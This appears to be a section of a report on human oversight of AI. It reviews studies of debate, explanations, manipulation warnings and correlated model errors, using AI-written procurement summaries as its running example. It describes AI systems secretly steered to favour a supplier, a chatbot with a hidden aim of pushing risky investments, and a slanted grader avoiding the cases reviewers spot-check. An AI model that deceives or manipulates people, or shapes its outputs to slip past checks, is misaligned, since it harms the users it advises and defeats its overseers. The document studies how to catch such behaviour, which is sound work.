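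Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this by having judges answer questions about stories they could not read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after reading a debate, compared with 60% when they had only the question and the possible answers. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) recount in *Confirmation bias* that more capable single advisers made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often whether the advisers were right or wrong.

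The lamp summary resembles the case a single adviser would make for Norgate. An opponent with access to the bids would have a reason to mention the late-repair penalties, so debate is one of the few kinds of help aimed directly at omissions. But an opponent would also look for something to attack in a fair summary, and any one-page summary of 180 pages leaves things out. The committee could therefore see a plausible objection to every summary, fair or not.

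Later work suggests that debate may help less in ordinary use. Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people difficult questions and an AI model to help answer them. The model was right about 75% of the time, and participants were told it was usually right. Everyone could talk to it freely, but half first read its arguments for both possible answers. Reading both sides made people more accurate when the AI was wrong but gave no overall advantage. This was not a full debate, because neither argument was written in response to the other.

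The overall result hides a trade-off that matters when steering is rare. If the AI is wrong on a quarter of questions, a 4-point loss on the questions it gets right cancels out a 12-point gain on those it gets wrong. With a similar trade-off, reviewers at the national agency would catch about one more steered summary every four days but raise 80 more false alarms a day. That could still be worthwhile for the largest contracts.

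Judges may also do well because they know things that the AI does not. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with an AI had outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. On factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the AI were less likely to answer correctly. The pairs may have succeeded largely because people used their own answer when they knew it and accepted the AI's when they did not. A reviewer who has not read the bids has no such knowledge.

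### Explanations and the cost of checking

An explanation seems likely to help a reviewer catch errors only if it makes checking less work than redoing the task. Otherwise she must either repeat the whole task or trust the machine. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops where people oversaw an AI system that graded students' tests. At first, most of them graded the tests by hand and compared their marks with the system's. They soon found this inefficient and proposed checking only selected cases, such as tests with zero or full marks. This is a sensible way to find accidental errors, but a system steered to favour certain students could avoid extreme marks.

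Jain and colleagues' experiments support the idea that making checking easier helps. They tested ten forms of AI assistance on the sentences where the AI rater was least confident. Showing people the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence led them to rely on it too much. Showing only search results and quotations helped when the AI was right and did not hurt when it was wrong. This saved people the work of searching but left the judgement to them. With this form of assistance, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy.

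As raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and assistance that pushed them toward an answer became harmful. A reviewer who is good at finding evidence gains little from a machine that finds it for her, and may do worse if the machine also suggests an answer.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports more mixed results from a large experiment in which 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. Some worked without AI, while others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its five most likely diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Those who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis.

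Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify the model's errors, but their figures give little support for this. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time with the plain format. With the list, they followed its first suggestion 80.0% of the time. The model was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning, in 80% of cases instead of 75%. Among cases where it was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant advantage. The explanations may have helped mainly because they came with better diagnoses and made radiologists more willing to accept correct ones.

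These comparisons are rough, because the step-by-step answers were wrong in only four cases, and those were not always the cases that were wrong in the other formats. But they are consistent with Jabbour and colleagues' finding that highlighting the parts of an X-ray a model had relied on did not significantly reduce the harm from slanted models. A physician can't tell from a highlighted area that the model overestimates pneumonia in old people, and recognizing that an argument is wrong may take as much expertise as making the diagnosis.

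It seems that explanations meant to expose errors must make answers easy to check, but this does not guarantee that they will expose the errors. The Greek teachers only had to count correct answers, and wrong proposed marks still influenced them. In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues let people research an AI's answers online, and they became more confident in the answers even when the answers were wrong.

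The form of the evidence also determines which errors are quick to check. If every sentence in the lamp summary linked to a page of a bid, a reviewer could quickly confirm that each was true and would probably approve the summary with more confidence. A table with a row for each supplier and columns for price, repair time, penalties and lost contracts would be more useful, because an empty cell would prompt her to search that bid for the missing fact, which takes much less time than reading all 180 pages.

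### Exposing manipulation as it happens

Telling people about a hidden aim can help even if it does not make the facts easier to check. General warnings did not stop slanted autocomplete from changing people's opinions, and "Sponsored" labels had little effect in the book experiment. Smith and colleagues tried more specific warnings in an interface called DISARM, which highlights manipulative phrases in a chatbot's replies, names the tactic, and describes the hidden incentive it may serve.

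In the trial, 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective, such as pushing them toward risky investments. About half saw the disclosures, starting after the chatbot's third reply. People who saw them moved 3.3 points on a 100-point scale toward the belief the chatbot was promoting, compared with 15.3 points for people who didn't. Those who saw the disclosures also rated the advice as more biased, at 5.6 out of 7 compared with 4.3.

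People could resist the chatbot without confronting it. Those with the disclosures challenged its motives in fewer than 5% of their messages and carried on with the conversation in about 40%. Silence or politeness is therefore a poor sign that someone has missed the manipulation.

The interface took the tactic and incentive in each label from the plan the chatbot made before writing its reply, so the result shows what accurate disclosure could achieve, not what a detector could. The researchers chose this design after the AI classifier that used only the text had agreed poorly with human judges. In real use, a system that was steering people would be unlikely to provide its plan.

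Everyone in the experiment also talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment can't show how much good advice people would reject because of false warnings. At the agency's prevalence of steered summaries, even a detector that caught every one and had a false-alarm rate of 1% would give about ten false warnings for each correct one, and reviewers might soon learn to ignore the warnings.

### When the helper shares the fault

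A model that helps reviewers cannot point out a fault it fails to recognise. Saunders and colleagues used the same model to write summaries and to criticise them. Such a critic can still be useful, because recognising an error is often easier than avoiding it. But their tests suggested that models could sometimes detect that an answer was poor without producing a criticism that explained the problem to a person.

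Using a different model reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, models choosing wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. More accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The AI-written programs in Ron and colleagues' experiment also failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

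These studies measured accidental errors. If a supplier has tampered with one company's model, another company's model is unlikely to have the same hidden aim. A second model may therefore protect better against deliberate steering than the correlations suggest. It would protect less against slants that many models learn from similar training, such as a preference for confident writing.

Reviewers may also stop looking for faults that the AI assistant does not mention. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that people who receive an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant, which could cancel the benefit of involving them. A small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) offers weak evidence of this, since it covered only one research paper. Four people who rated the paper from the same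 AI critique gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original referees had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The narrower range suggests that the four followed the critique, which would make their ratings closer to one independent opinion than four.

Suppose a helper flags 60% of steered summaries and the agency's reviewers flag 33% without it. If they judge independently and either flag is enough, together they catch 73%. If the reviewers only confirm the helper's flags and approve everything else, they catch 60%. If the helper shares most of the writing system's blind spots and flags only 10%, reviewers who defer to it catch 10%, compared with 33% on their own.

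Keeping the helper's opinion separate can prevent this. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a trial in which AI assessed mammograms as an extra radiologist would, and the two human readers did not see its results. Any case the AI scored above a set risk threshold went to a joint discussion, even if neither reader had flagged it. This did better than conventional reading. The gain may be smaller than when radiologists can use the AI's marks, as they could in MASAI. Hernström and colleagues report that two earlier studies with AI in a similar role found only 4–5% more cancers, compared with 29% in MASAI. But the studies used different software, so keeping the AI's opinion separate may not explain the gap.

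An agency could directly measure how much reviewers defer to its helper by planting steered summaries that the helper fails to flag. If reviewers with the helper catch fewer of these than reviewers without it, the helper is making them less careful in the cases where only they can catch the steering.
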